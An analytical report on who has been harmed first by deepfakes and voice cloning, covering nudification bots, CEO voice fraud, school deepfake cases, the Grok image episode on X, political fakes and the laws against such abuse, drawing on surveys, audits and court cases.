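The bot's operators had polled their users on whom they wanted to undress. Seventy percent chose private individuals and 16 percent chose celebrities. *Naked ‘deepfake’ photos of thousands of women shared online* (Singh, 2020) gives a more specific figure from the report: 63 percent were mainly interested in women they knew in real life. The poll covers only users who chose to answer, and it measures what they wanted rather than what they did. But Sensity's staff also looked at the shared pictures, and most seemed to come from social media or private messages.

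The operators posted their poll on 23 July 2019, while Deeptrace was finishing the count in which 99 percent of the women were entertainers. (The poll stayed open, so many of the answers may have come later.) The two groups of victims therefore overlapped in time, with different tools serving different wishes, and it would be misleading to say that men moved on from actresses to their acquaintances. The contrast is also partly due to measurement, because Deeptrace's method could hardly detect private women and Sensity's could.

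Other things had changed besides the number of photographs needed. The bot was free, worked on a phone and produced stills, which are easier to fake than video, and 70 percent of the users who gave a location were in Russia or other former Soviet countries. Nobody has separated the effects of these factors. The two men in the advisory are still good evidence that source material mattered, because they wanted videos of women they knew more than a year before the bot existed. A forecaster who read about them in 2018 and considered what would happen once a single picture was enough could have predicted that the next victims would be women the users knew.

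Women who were not famous were also more vulnerable than celebrities. Most viewers know that a famous actress has not made a pornographic film, but they don't know this about a classmate or a colleague. Chesney and Citron pointed out that employers search for applicants' names online and find it easier to reject someone than to check whether a picture is real.

### Did the fear of political fakes hide the abuse of women?

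Cole observed early on that as larger outlets took up the story, they moved "straight past sex and consent" to what would happen if someone faked a video of Donald Trump launching nuclear weapons. Habgood-Coote later built a philosophical argument around the same complaint.

Habgood-Coote was replying to writers who feared that deepfakes would destroy the public's ability to know what is true. One of them, the philosopher Regina Rini, argued in 2020 that video acts as a backstop for what people tell each other. Speakers are more honest when a camera may be running, and listeners can check the recording afterwards. Once anyone can fake a video, it loses this role because viewers have to trust whoever made it. Habgood-Coote answers that viewers always had to trust people. They rely on photographers, editors and newspapers to follow certain norms and to punish colleagues who break them. Fakers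 have broken those norms since the nineteenth century, so he thinks deepfakes make video somewhat less reliable but do not change why people trust it.

He argues that talk of collapse drew attention to detection software and to politicians, who can at least produce evidence of what they really said. But he thinks the worst harms fall on minority and marginalised groups. He argues that pornographic deepfakes do their damage as sexist propaganda because they treat women's faces and bodies as interchangeable parts, and that it hardly matters to this damage whether anyone believes them.

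The history up to 2020 supports his claim about who was hurt. His claim about attention is plausible, since IEEE Spectrum reported in 2019 that panels of the US Congress had met to consider whether faked scandals would undermine democracy. But he and Cole describe the coverage without counting it, and Citron's work shows that one person could worry about both elections and the abuse of women. He also underrates deception. The YouTuber's young viewers wondered whether the video was real, and a private woman's acquaintances may assume that a video of her is. In the University of Leeds release *The philosophy of deepfakes* (2023), he said that making a deepfake is not as simple as pressing a button. He was thinking of convincing video, but making fake still pictures of women had been about that simple since 2019.

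People who feared for elections can reply that the harm was merely late. Lawfare's *All’s Clear for Deepfakes* disputed the conclusion of Hwang and other commentators that the danger had passed. During the 2020 election in Delhi, voters came across deepfake videos of the politician Manoj Tiwari criticising a rival in several languages, according to SPRF (2024). Four years later there was still little sign of the expected damage. Diálogo Político (2025) judged the warnings about the many elections of 2024 "overblown or at least premature", since in most of them few people saw AI-generated fakes.

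By 2026 a major party organisation in the United States, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, was openly using deepfakes. It released one of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, in which he appears to read his old social media posts aloud. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the video had a tiny label in the corner marking it as AI-generated, which many voters might miss. An AI video also circulated in the primary that the Kentucky congressman Thomas Massie lost that year. According to The Fulcrum, Trump's endorsement of Massie's opponent and tens of millions of dollars in outside spending probably mattered more, and the video's effect on the result is "honestly unknowable".

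The best experiment on the question, *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025), found that new deepfakes made with a professional actor were about as believable as the same kind of falsehood in text or audio. This is evidence against the idea that video is especially deceptive. But when asked to tell real videos from fakes, many participants mistook a genuine video for a deepfake if it showed a leading politician of their own party in a scandal. The danger seen in Gabon and Malaysia therefore seems real, and it can arise without anyone making a deepfake.

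Political harm did occur in Gabon soon after Crootof's deadline, but the video involved was apparently genuine. Nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of an election. The abuse of women began with the first videos and continued as the tools multiplied. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake generators on a single platform, and ASIS International reports that 96 percent of the generators they analysed targeted identifiable women. Talarico knew about his video and who had made it, and could respond publicly, but most of the women on the Telegram channels probably never knew their pictures were there.

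## 2019 to 2026: cloned voices, from company executives to families

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from someone he believed was his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the fraudsters called again to say the parent company had repaid the money, then called a third time that day to ask for more. The refund had not arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number, so the executive refused. The first payment had already been moved to Mexico, and investigators had no suspects.

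This is the first well-known fraud in which criminals seem to have used a cloned voice, meaning speech that software generates to sound like a particular person. The evidence that they used software is thin. ICAEW's *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* (2025), a guide for accountants, reports that the case surfaced only through the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which kept the companies anonymous. Rüdiger Kirsch, the insurer's fraud expert, said the executive had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Kirsch then tried a commercial program on his own voice and thought the result sounded real. His test shows that software could have produced the voice on the call, but so could a good mimic. The AI Incident Database's entry *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic Voice of a UK-Based Firm's CEO's Boss* says the fraudsters "allegedly" used AI.

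The fraudsters copied one man's voice to deceive another, and the two men were vulnerable for different reasons. Anyone whose speech has been recorded can have their voice copied, but the person deceived has to know the voice and be ready to act on it. In a forecast, the phrase "victims of voice cloning" could mean either group.

### Why companies came first

In July 2019 the security company Symantec said it knew of three more cases in which callers had used what seemed to be faked voices of chief executives to trick senior financial staff into transferring money. The criminals took millions of dollars from each company, according to Axios' *The coming deepfakes threat to businesses* (2019). These cases are weaker evidence than the energy firm's case because Symantec sells protection against such attacks and named none of the victims.

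The cost of cloning a voice explains much of why criminals targeted executives. A data scientist quoted in the BBC's *Fake voices 'help cyber-crooks steal cash'* said that a good fake typically took hours of high-quality audio and thousands of pounds' worth of computing. At that price, a criminal who cloned a grandson's voice to ask for bail money would probably have lost money. A chief executive's earnings calls, conference talks and media appearances usually provided enough audio, and the company's employees could transfer large sums and were used to urgent requests to do so.

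Fraudsters also had a working method, because they had impersonated company bosses by email for years. A forecaster in 2018 could have started from that crime and looked for bosses with hours of speech online. That forecast would have been fairly good, though it may seem accurate partly because corporate losses are recorded sooner. The energy firm was exposed but not very vulnerable, because its insurer, Euler Hermes, paid its claim in full.

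### From hours of speech to seconds

Cloning a voice was already taking less audio in 2019, as a Symantec researcher pointed out in Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice technology claims first fraud victims*. Research systems had been able to imitate people from three seconds of speech since 2018, but the likeness dropped sharply for anyone who didn't sound similar to the speakers in their training data.

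In January 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) described VALL-E, a Microsoft system that could imitate a stranger's voice from a three-second recording. Earlier systems had trained on at most about 600 hours of speech, while VALL-E trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobook recordings from more than 7,000 speakers. Like the program that made fake nude images of women from one photograph, VALL-E needed little material from its target because its developers had already done most of the training on other people.

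VALL-E generates speech much as a chatbot generates text. An existing program cuts each second of sound into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight codes, so three seconds become 1,800 codes. VALL-E uses those codes and the words it has to speak to predict the codes that would follow if the same person kept talking. It predicts the first code of every slice in order, since that code carries most of what identifies the speaker, and then fills in the other seven. The original program then turns the new codes back into sound.

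Listeners in one test found VALL-E's speech about as natural as real recordings, but less like the speaker. They rated its likeness 3.81 out of 5, compared with 4.29 for real recordings of the same person. Longer samples helped. *Improving Language Model-Based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2023) described three seconds as too short to capture someone's personal way of speaking, and *ZeSTA* (2026) still treated scarce recordings as a difficulty. The popular claim that three seconds are enough is therefore true of the sound of a voice, but less true of the speaking habits that a mother would know best.

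Wang and colleagues warned that people might use a system like VALL-E to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification, but they named no group of victims. They also reported that VALL-E did worse with accents that were rare in the audiobooks it was trained on, which would have given speakers with those accents some protection from copying, at least in 2023.

Microsoft did not release VALL-E, but the same month the start-up ElevenLabs opened a trial of its own cloning service to the public. The service asked for a sample of more than a minute, according to ForkLog. Criminals had been limited mostly to public figures when cloning a voice took hours of audio. Many private people have posted a minute of themselves talking.

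### Performers

The first known victims of ElevenLabs' new voice-cloning service were still famous people. Vice reported that within weeks, members of the forum 4chan had apparently used it to make the actress Emma Watson and the podcaster Joe Rogan seem to say racist and otherwise abusive things. In one clip, Watson appeared to read from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, according to Fortune (2023). ElevenLabs responded by stopping free users from creating custom voices and promising to ban abusive accounts, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023).

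The trolls picked celebrities because they wanted voices that other people on the forum would recognise, as the makers of face-swapped videos had. A shortage of recordings cannot explain the choice, since they could have cloned a neighbour's voice. Few listeners can have believed that Watson was reading Hitler aloud, so almost all the harm fell on the person whose voice was copied.

Voice actors are exposed because they sell clean recordings of their speech. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage took jobs through the freelancing site Fiverr and made recordings that they believed were for research, according to the law firm Offit Kurman. They later heard their own voices in YouTube videos and podcasts. They sued the company Lovo, accusing it of selling clones of their voices to its subscribers under made-up names, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context*.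 The injury is the taking of their voices without permission, whether or not they also lost work to the clones.

In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the voice actors' trademark claims against Lovo and most of their copyright claims. He added that they were not "without remedy", because they could sue under Sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, according to MLex's *Lovo escapes copyright, trademark claims over AI-powered voice product* (2025). Those sections descend from a 1903 act that New York passed after Abigail Roberson lost her case over a flour company's advertisements. The act was written for portraits, but it helped the voice actors more than copyright law did. They may still recover little. Lovo's bankruptcy filing in May 2026 listed assets of $245,224 and paused the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s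 Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Calls in a relative's voice

In June 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee that she had answered a call and heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man then came on the line, said he had kidnapped the girl and demanded a million dollars. Before paying anything, DeStefano learned that her daughter was safe on a ski trip. Her case would not appear in a count of money lost, although for some minutes she believed that a stranger had her child.

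DeStefano was certain that she had heard her daughter's voice. She may have been right, but even before voice-cloning software was available, many victims of the "grandparent scam" were sure they recognized the caller's voice. In that scam, a caller pretends to be a grandchild in trouble, cries so that the voice is hard to make out, and lets the frightened relative supply the name. As in the energy firm's case, it is uncertain whether DeStefano's caller used a cloned voice, but families seldom have an insurer to investigate.

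A cloned voice causes a first harm here only if it gets more people to pay or reaches people the older trick did not. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. A first harm is at least plausible, because cloning is cheap enough for a criminal to profit from a few thousand dollars, which makes ordinary households worth targeting.

People whose voices are cloned are probably younger than the people deceived by the clones. Young people post a lot of video of themselves, which scammers can copy, and have parents and grandparents who would pay to rescue them. There are no counts of people whose voices have been cloned, and a teenager may never learn that a stranger has used hers.

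### The false Biden calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary, thousands of voters got a recorded call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It urged Democrats to save their votes for November, wrongly implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, was behind the calls and later described them as a warning about AI. The calls displayed the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former head of the state party, who was not involved.

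Falling prices left Biden more exposed to voice cloning. Kramer paid a magician $150 for the recording, when in 2019 a good clone had cost thousands of pounds. The drop in the amount of audio needed made no difference to Biden, whose voice had been easy to copy for years because few people have left more recordings.

Biden won the primary comfortably on write-in votes, and nobody has established how many people stayed at home because of the call. Federal regulators fined Kramer $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The call was the kind of attack forecasters had feared since 2018, a fake of a politician released just before a vote. It reached voters, so it supports their forecasts better than anything from the 2018 midterms, but it is not known to have changed a result. Voters who believed the call were more vulnerable than Biden, because he could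 deny it in the national news, while anyone who stayed at home could not vote in the primary afterwards.

### Are older people hit first and worst?

*Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (Gottfried, Park and Anderson, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey report, found that 84 percent of Americans thought people aged 65 and over were very or extremely likely to fall victim to online scams, compared with 22 percent who thought so of people aged 30 and under. Older respondents largely agreed about their own age group.

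The earliest known targets of cloned voices were executives and finance officers, not older people. Celebrities came next. Whether older people are hit worst is harder to answer. The main source is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which collects complaints about internet crime and counted those involving AI for the first time. It recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million.

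Victims reported losing just over $5 million to callers posing as relatives in distress, about half a percent of the total losses. Most of the total went into fake investments.

| Type of AI-linked complaint | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 |
| Business email compromise (fake payment orders) | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
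| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | $34,000 |
| Romance and confidence fraud, including distress calls | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,000 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |

(Data breaches, phishing and a long list of smaller categories account for another $82 million or so. The published categories add up to only about $799 million, and the report does not explain the gap.)

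In the investment frauds, criminals use chatbots to hold thousands of different conversations at once, or use fake videos and voices of celebrities to recommend a scheme. The FBI does not separate cloned voices from generated text, so the $893 million does not measure voice cloning alone. The FBI counts a complaint as related to AI if the complaint mentions AI, so the total leaves out victims who never suspected AI and presumably includes some who blamed it wrongly.

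People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of these complaints, or 14 percent, but reported $352 million of the losses, or 39 percent. They lost about $112,000 per complaint, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else. Roughly three in ten American adults are over 60, so older people filed fewer complaints than their share of the population would suggest. Giving an age is optional, and about 22 percent of all complaints to the FBI in 2025 did not include one. If the same was true of the AI complaints, older people filed about 18 percent of those that gave an age, which is still below their share of adults. Older people may also be slower to suspect AI, in which case some of their complaints would not be counted here.

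Surveys of random samples avoid part of this problem, because they also reach people who never complained. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 9,397 adults and found that 26 percent of those aged 18 to 29 had at some time lost money to an online scam or attack, compared with 15 percent of those aged 65 and over, even though the older group had had many more years in which to lose it. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 adults made with the Stop Scams Alliance, found that 6 percent had lost money to a scam in 2025, with similar rates across age groups. Neither survey supports the belief that older people fall for scams more often. Both covered scams in general, though, and scams that imitate a grandchild's voice could have a different pattern.

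As in the FTC's complaints, the group that is deceived less often can still lose more money. In Pew's survey, the youngest adults were about 1.7 times as likely as the oldest to have lost money, so the oldest would lose more per person if their average loss per victim was more than 1.7 times as large. In the FBI's AI complaints, the average loss for people over 60 was four times that of everyone else. If that ratio held for the people Pew surveyed, the oldest would lose about 2.3 times as much per person as the youngest. The two sources cover different crimes and age groups, so 2.3 is only an illustration. The most likely reason for the larger losses is that older people have more savings, which investment fraud targets.

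Complaints exaggerate the difference, however. In the Gallup survey, victims reported 3 percent of scams under $125 to federal authorities, and 20 percent of those of $2,000 or more. Suppose that scammers deceive 100 younger people, 10 of whom lose a large sum and 90 a small one, and 60 older people, 30 of whom lose a large sum and 30 a small one. At Gallup's rates, the authorities would hear from about five of the younger victims and seven of the older ones. An official who saw only the complaints would wrongly conclude that scammers deceived more older people than younger ones.

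The surveys also have weaknesses. Gallup's details about scams come from 472 households, and the victims themselves judged whether AI had played a part. They thought it had in 12 percent of cases. Since 6 percent of adults lost money to scams, this suggests that about 0.7 percent lost money in 2025 to a scam they believed involved AI.

Surveys by security companies give far higher numbers. In 2023 McAfee reported that one in ten of about 7,000 adults surveyed in seven countries had personally encountered an AI voice scam, and that 77 percent of victims had lost money. Some of the difference arises because McAfee's question covered any time in the past and included failed attempts. But a forecaster should not take a base rate from such a survey, because respondents had no reliable way to tell a cloned voice from an impostor on a bad line, and the company had a product to sell them.

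Dollars are also a poor measure of who is hurt worst. Half of the scams in the Gallup survey cost $500 or less, but 58 percent of victim households with incomes under $80,000 called the loss a moderate or severe hardship. A retired person who loses $112,000 in savings has little time to earn it back, and a young family that loses its rent money may have nowhere to live next month. The evidence supports the claim that older people lose the most money per case, which is narrower than the popular claim. It also suggests that poverty deserves as much attention as age. Gottfried and colleagues found that 26 percent of people with lower incomes had lost money to online scams, compared with 15 percent of those with upper incomes.

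### People who lose their speech

Some of the people who gain most from voice cloning are losing their speech to illness. Jennifer Wexton, a member of Congress from Virginia with a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives in July 2024 using a clone of her voice made from recordings of her earlier speeches. For years, patients who wanted a synthetic version of their voice had to record hundreds of sentences while they could still speak clearly. Many learned of this too late or were too ill to finish.

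Cloning systems came to need less speech, which helped these patients for the same reason that it helped criminals. Doctors in Rhode Island used Voice Engine, a cloning system that OpenAI had decided not to release widely, to recreate the voice of a young woman who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. They needed only a few seconds of a video she had made for a school project, and an impostor could have used the same clip. Early systems copied unusual accents badly, so patients who had them were harder to impersonate but would also have got a worse copy of their own voice.

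Motor neurone disease, Parkinson's disease, stroke and throat cancer mostly occur later in life, so many of the people who could benefit from voice cloning are older, as are many of those who lose the most money to scams that use it. A developer who considered only fraud might require every customer to read a new sentence aloud before cloning a voice. This would stop a stranger who had only a clip from Instagram, but it would also exclude people who can no longer speak.

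## 2022 to 2026: image generators, schoolchildren and the undressing of strangers

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures. The company published the program's weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone could download a copy, run it at home and change it. Users could remove the filter against nudity, and the company could not recall their copies. It also gave up the ability to add checks on users later, which a company running a voice-cloning service keeps.

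Image generators like Stable Diffusion learn from huge collections of captioned pictures. In training, developers add random noise to each picture and the program learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, guided by the user's description. The collections come from the web and are too big for anyone to look through. In 2023, researchers found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in one collection used to train Stable Diffusion and other popular models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

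A boy who wanted a fake nude of a classmate did not need to understand the technology, because businesses had built phone apps that made the image for him. These apps turn a headshot or a holiday picture into a sexual image within seconds, and many do not work on pictures of men, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. The 2019 Telegram bot could already do much of this, but the later apps were more numerous and made more convincing pictures. A forecaster in 2020 could have predicted that schoolboys would use such apps on their classmates, because they had phones and pictures of every girl in the class and didn't worry much about the law.

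### Classmates

In September 2023 girls in Almendralejo, a town of about 30,000 people in south-western Spain, learned that fake nude pictures of them were circulating on other children's phones. More than 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward. Local boys had made the pictures from ordinary photographs on the girls' social media accounts. One girl's mother, a gynaecologist with a large online following, posted a video about it and urged other families to speak up. A similar case might never have become public in a town where no parent had such an audience.

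Spanish law does not hold children under 14 criminally responsible, so some of the boys could not be prosecuted. In 2024 a youth court in Badajoz, the provincial capital, convicted 15 minors of creating child abuse images and of offences against the girls' moral integrity. It gave them a year's probation and ordered them to attend classes on equality and the responsible use of technology.

The South Korean cases a year later were on a national scale. In August 2024 journalists and volunteers exposed Telegram groups, many of them organised by school or university, whose members traded fake sexual pictures of girls and women they knew, including teachers. South Korean police recorded 1,202 sexual deepfake cases that year and arrested 682 people. Of those arrested, 548 (80 percent) were teenagers, including 104 who were under 14 and too young for criminal punishment. Teenagers may make up a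 smaller share of offenders than of arrests, since an adult stranger is probably harder to catch than a boy in the victim's class.

In September 2024 South Korea's National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, with up to three years in prison. It also dropped a requirement that prosecutors prove the maker intended to distribute the picture. That requirement had left a gap for pictures made in private, as New York's 1903 act had.

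South Korea already had a long history of sexual image abuse, which Qiwei and colleagues (2026) trace in *My body is not your Porn*. They argue that weak official responses and online norms helped make it seem normal, and they cite an estimate that more than half the women in sexual deepfakes are South Korean. A forecaster could have taken the many South Korean pop singers in Deeptrace's 2019 count as a hint about where ordinary women would be attacked next, but only a weak one, because the singers have fans worldwide.

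Surveys give some idea of how common the abuse is among pupils. In 2025 the American child-safety organisation Thorn reported on a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. About 6 percent said that someone had made a fake nude of them, and about one in eight said they knew somebody it had happened to. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking*, a later Australian survey of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18, found that AI played a part in more than a quarter of cases of image-based child sexual abuse.

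At least one in 25 of the young Australians surveyed had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before the age of 18 or had a close friend who had. EducationHQ equates this to at least one young person in every final-year classroom. But the share who were victims must be lower, because several friends can report the same victim. The survey's category also covers more than fake nudes. The evidence that most victims at school are girls comes mainly from schools' reports and criminal cases, which could miss boys who are too embarrassed to complain. But the apps don't work on pictures of men, which also suggests that most victims are girls.

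### Child abuse imagery

The court in Badajoz put the boys' pictures in the same legal category as the material that adult offenders make and trade. The main public count of that material comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse imagery online and works to remove it. Its analysts confirmed 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Figures it released in November 2025 showed that girls appeared in 94 percent of the illegal AI images it had found that year.

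The jump in videos came as video generators became much more convincing, which suggests that offenders adopted the new tools almost at once. But the count does not show how many children they harmed, because one child can appear in many videos, some videos show a child who does not exist, and the analysts count only what they find. Some of the AI imagery puts real victims of past abuse into new scenes. These victims, some of them now adults, are among the most vulnerable people harmed by image generators, and a survey of pupils would miss them.

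### Grok and the women of X

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which users of Musk's social network X can use by mentioning it in a public reply. In late December 2025, X let users have Grok alter pictures that other people had posted. Within days, many were asking it to put women into bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok published the results in the same thread.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making and spreading such a picture had previously taken several steps. The offender had to find a tool, get a photograph, make the picture in private and then post it somewhere else. On X the photograph, the tool and the audience were in one place, so an offender could act on a picture he happened to scroll past, without knowing the woman or planning anything. The woman was also more likely to find out, since the fake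 could appear under her post.

The targets included celebrities, some children, and women who had simply posted pictures of themselves. Ashley St. Clair, a target and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January.

On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image-making in public replies to paying subscribers, though non-subscribers could still make images with Grok elsewhere. According to an audit of 43 incidents, which Fontana and colleagues cite, this earned money from the feature without dealing with the danger. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. The European Commission opened its own later that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

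The best-known figure for the episode comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. It sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million pictures that Grok made on X in the 11 days from 29 December. It judged about 65 percent of the sample to be sexualised and photorealistic, which scales up to about 3 million pictures. In the sample, 101 of the pictures appeared to show children, or an estimated 23,000 overall.

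If the sample was random, sampling error alone puts the number for children between about 19,000 and 28,000. The choice of definitions matters more. The researchers classified finished pictures without looking at what users had asked for. The 3 million therefore includes altered photographs of real women, pictures of people who do not exist, and perhaps some pictures that users requested of themselves. Many later accounts, including that of Fontana and colleagues, describe all 3 million as images of real people, which the method could not establish.

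Fontana and colleagues did look at the requests, but they collected their data after the restrictions, between 19 February and 27 March. They used ten accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times and save the latest conversations, about 2 million in all. Grok had made a picture in 51,477 of them, and 50,041 of those could still be analysed. An AI model flagged 2,643 as sexual requests about a real person that Grok had fulfilled, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented. Without those cases, the share is 2.94 percent.

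X's restrictions clearly did not end the abuse. The figures of 65 percent before and 3 percent after can't be compared to measure the reduction, because the first covers every sexualised picture and the second covers only explicit requests about real people. Nobody seems to have applied the second definition to the pictures from early January.

The model labelled 80.9 percent of the people in the confirmed cases as feminine-looking, and human checks found these labels almost always correct. It labelled 25.1 percent as content creators, 23.9 percent as celebrities and 22.7 percent as private individuals, but these labels matched the human reviewers' only 52 percent of the time. The safest conclusion is that many of the victims were not famous.

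The offenders were more concentrated, with the nine most active of the 839 accounts responsible for a fifth of the cases. Banning those nine would have been easy, though their owners could have opened new accounts. Another study that Fontana and colleagues cite tested how X handled complaints. Over three weeks, X removed nothing that the researchers reported as non-consensual sexual content, but it quickly took down pictures reported for copyright infringement. Copyright law helped the victims most although it was written for a different purpose, as was the law that most helped the voice actors in New York.

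### The families of the dead

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, released on 30 September 2025 with its own social app, harmed the families of dead public figures, a group few forecasters had named. The app required living people's consent before anyone could use their likeness, but it allowed videos of dead public figures. Within about a week, Zelda Williams publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the comedian Robin Williams. Bernice King made a similar plea about videos of her father, Martin Luther King Jr. In mid-October, after users had made disrespectful videos of him, OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request. It also said that representatives of recently dead public figures could ask it to block the use of their likenesses.

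A forecaster who divided victims into people whose likeness is copied and people deceived by the copy would have left Williams out. The video did not imitate her and was not meant to deceive her. She had not used the product either, whereas William Mumler's customers in the 1860s had asked for pictures of their dead.

OpenAI's rule requiring permission from living people was a clue that users would turn to dead celebrities, who cannot be asked and who left behind hours of film. It is less clear that this was a first harm, because a forecaster who required ten documented cases might not have found ten families who had spoken publicly. The families' distress was real, but much of the evidence for it comes from people with famous surnames, whom reporters were willing to listen to.

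### Members of parliament

Every member of a parliament has an official portrait online, so abusers have roughly the same source material for men and women. That makes parliaments a useful place to test what drives the abuse.

*Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), an audit for the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, searched 160 websites in July 2026 for the names of 5,872 members of the EU's 27 national parliaments. It found 138 women and nine men, or about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. Shultz also searched for 100 invented names as a check, and the only hits were seven that happened to match real adult performers.

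Women's odds of being found were 33 times as high as men's, where odds are the number of members found divided by the number not found. Shultz adjusted this figure for age, apparent migration background, seniority, politics and whether the country had a law on deepfakes, but the raw counts give almost the same ratio. The ratio is imprecise because only nine men were found, and a rough calculation from the raw counts puts it anywhere between about 17 and 66. In 2024, a similar search for members of the US Congress on 11 deepfake sites found women 70 times as likely as men to be targets, according to The 19th. That ratio is probably just as imprecise.

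Shultz found that women in senior office, such as ministers and party leaders, were substantially more likely to appear than other women. Ordinary members also have portraits online, so the cause is more likely to be fame than a better supply of pictures.

In the audit, "exposure" covers any member whose name turned up in one of six ways, which is broader than the word's usual meaning in the study of risk. Only one of the six is a fake sexual image that is still online. Others are "gateway" pages, which show a politician's biography and ordinary photographs beside a link to an undressing app, and search results left over from pages that no longer exist. *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* ("At least 147 members were targets of sexualised deepfakes") reports that the researchers found actual fake images or videos in only 38 cases (Rochel, 2026). A few of those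 may have been made with ordinary photo-editing software.

A gateway page shows exposure in the usual sense, because it makes an attack on that woman more likely. A leftover search result is harder to interpret, because it may come from an actual fake or from a site that used a politician's name to attract visitors and never had a picture of her. Eight of the nine men appeared only in leftover results, so at most one man can be among the 38 members with actual fakes. The stricter count therefore still supports the conclusion that the abuse falls on women, and if anything strengthens it.

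In a second audit, *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 sites in September for all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the women members, and four men. Only eight members, all women, appeared in fake images that were still online. The rise from one in 14 to one in six cannot show that members of the European Parliament are in more danger, because the second audit searched more sites.

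The choice of sites also biases both audits. Besides deepfake pornography sites, the lists include sites for celebrity leaks and candid pictures of women in public life. A man blackmailed with a fake nude in a private message would not show up on any of them.

### What the law can reach

The national audit found that exposure was no lower in countries with laws against deepfakes. This is weak evidence that such laws fail, since a country may pass one because it has a serious problem, and the sites are often abroad. Fontana and colleagues cite a more direct test, which found that a new American regulation did not reduce activity on three forums where people make these images.

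Most of these laws apply only after somebody has made a picture. Italy made spreading deepfakes a crime in October 2025, but the authorities act only when the victim complains, which she cannot do if she does not know about the picture. American and British rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. Fewer than half of countries, however, have laws on online abuse of any kind, according to a UN Women figure in IPU's *Combating non-consensual intimate imagery*.

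The EU has tried to act earlier, by banning the tools so that enforcement does not depend on a victim finding her picture. Since 2 December 2026 an amendment to its AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that produce child abuse material. In October 119 members of the European Parliament had called for enough money and staff to enforce the ban, according to Rochel. Shultz and colleagues want it to also cover gateway pages and the misuse of openly published models.

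The ban will probably be hardest to enforce against openly published models, because a regulator can order an app store to remove a product but cannot delete a model from someone's home computer. The ban may still protect many schoolgirls, because the classmates who targeted them mostly used apps that needed no skill, and many of those classmates would probably not have bothered with anything harder.

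### A survey that found more men

In November 2026 a team led by RMIT University in Melbourne published a survey that seems to contradict this. Of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, 7 percent had experienced AI-generated image abuse since turning 18. The rate was 10.2 percent among men and 3.8 percent among women, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). Women reported worse effects, including more fear for their safety and more damage to their mental and physical health.

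| Source | People counted | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Fontana and colleagues | People in sexualised pictures by Grok | 81% |
| Shultz | National members of parliament found on the sites | 94% |
| Shultz and colleagues | Members of the European Parliament found on the sites | 92% |
| Xinhua, on the RMIT survey | Adults who reported abuse | about 27% |

(The last figure assumes equal numbers of men and women.)

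Thousands of men and thousands of women answered, so chance cannot explain the difference. Some of the same researchers had earlier surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. That survey also found that men reported more victimisation than women, and that 2.2 percent of people had been victims of sexual deepfakes, according to the abstracts on one researcher's Google Research page, *Rebecca Umbach*. It is probably the source of the 2 percent that Le and Döring cite. If so, the upper bound of 3.4 percent for women was much too high, because it assumed that most of the victims were women.

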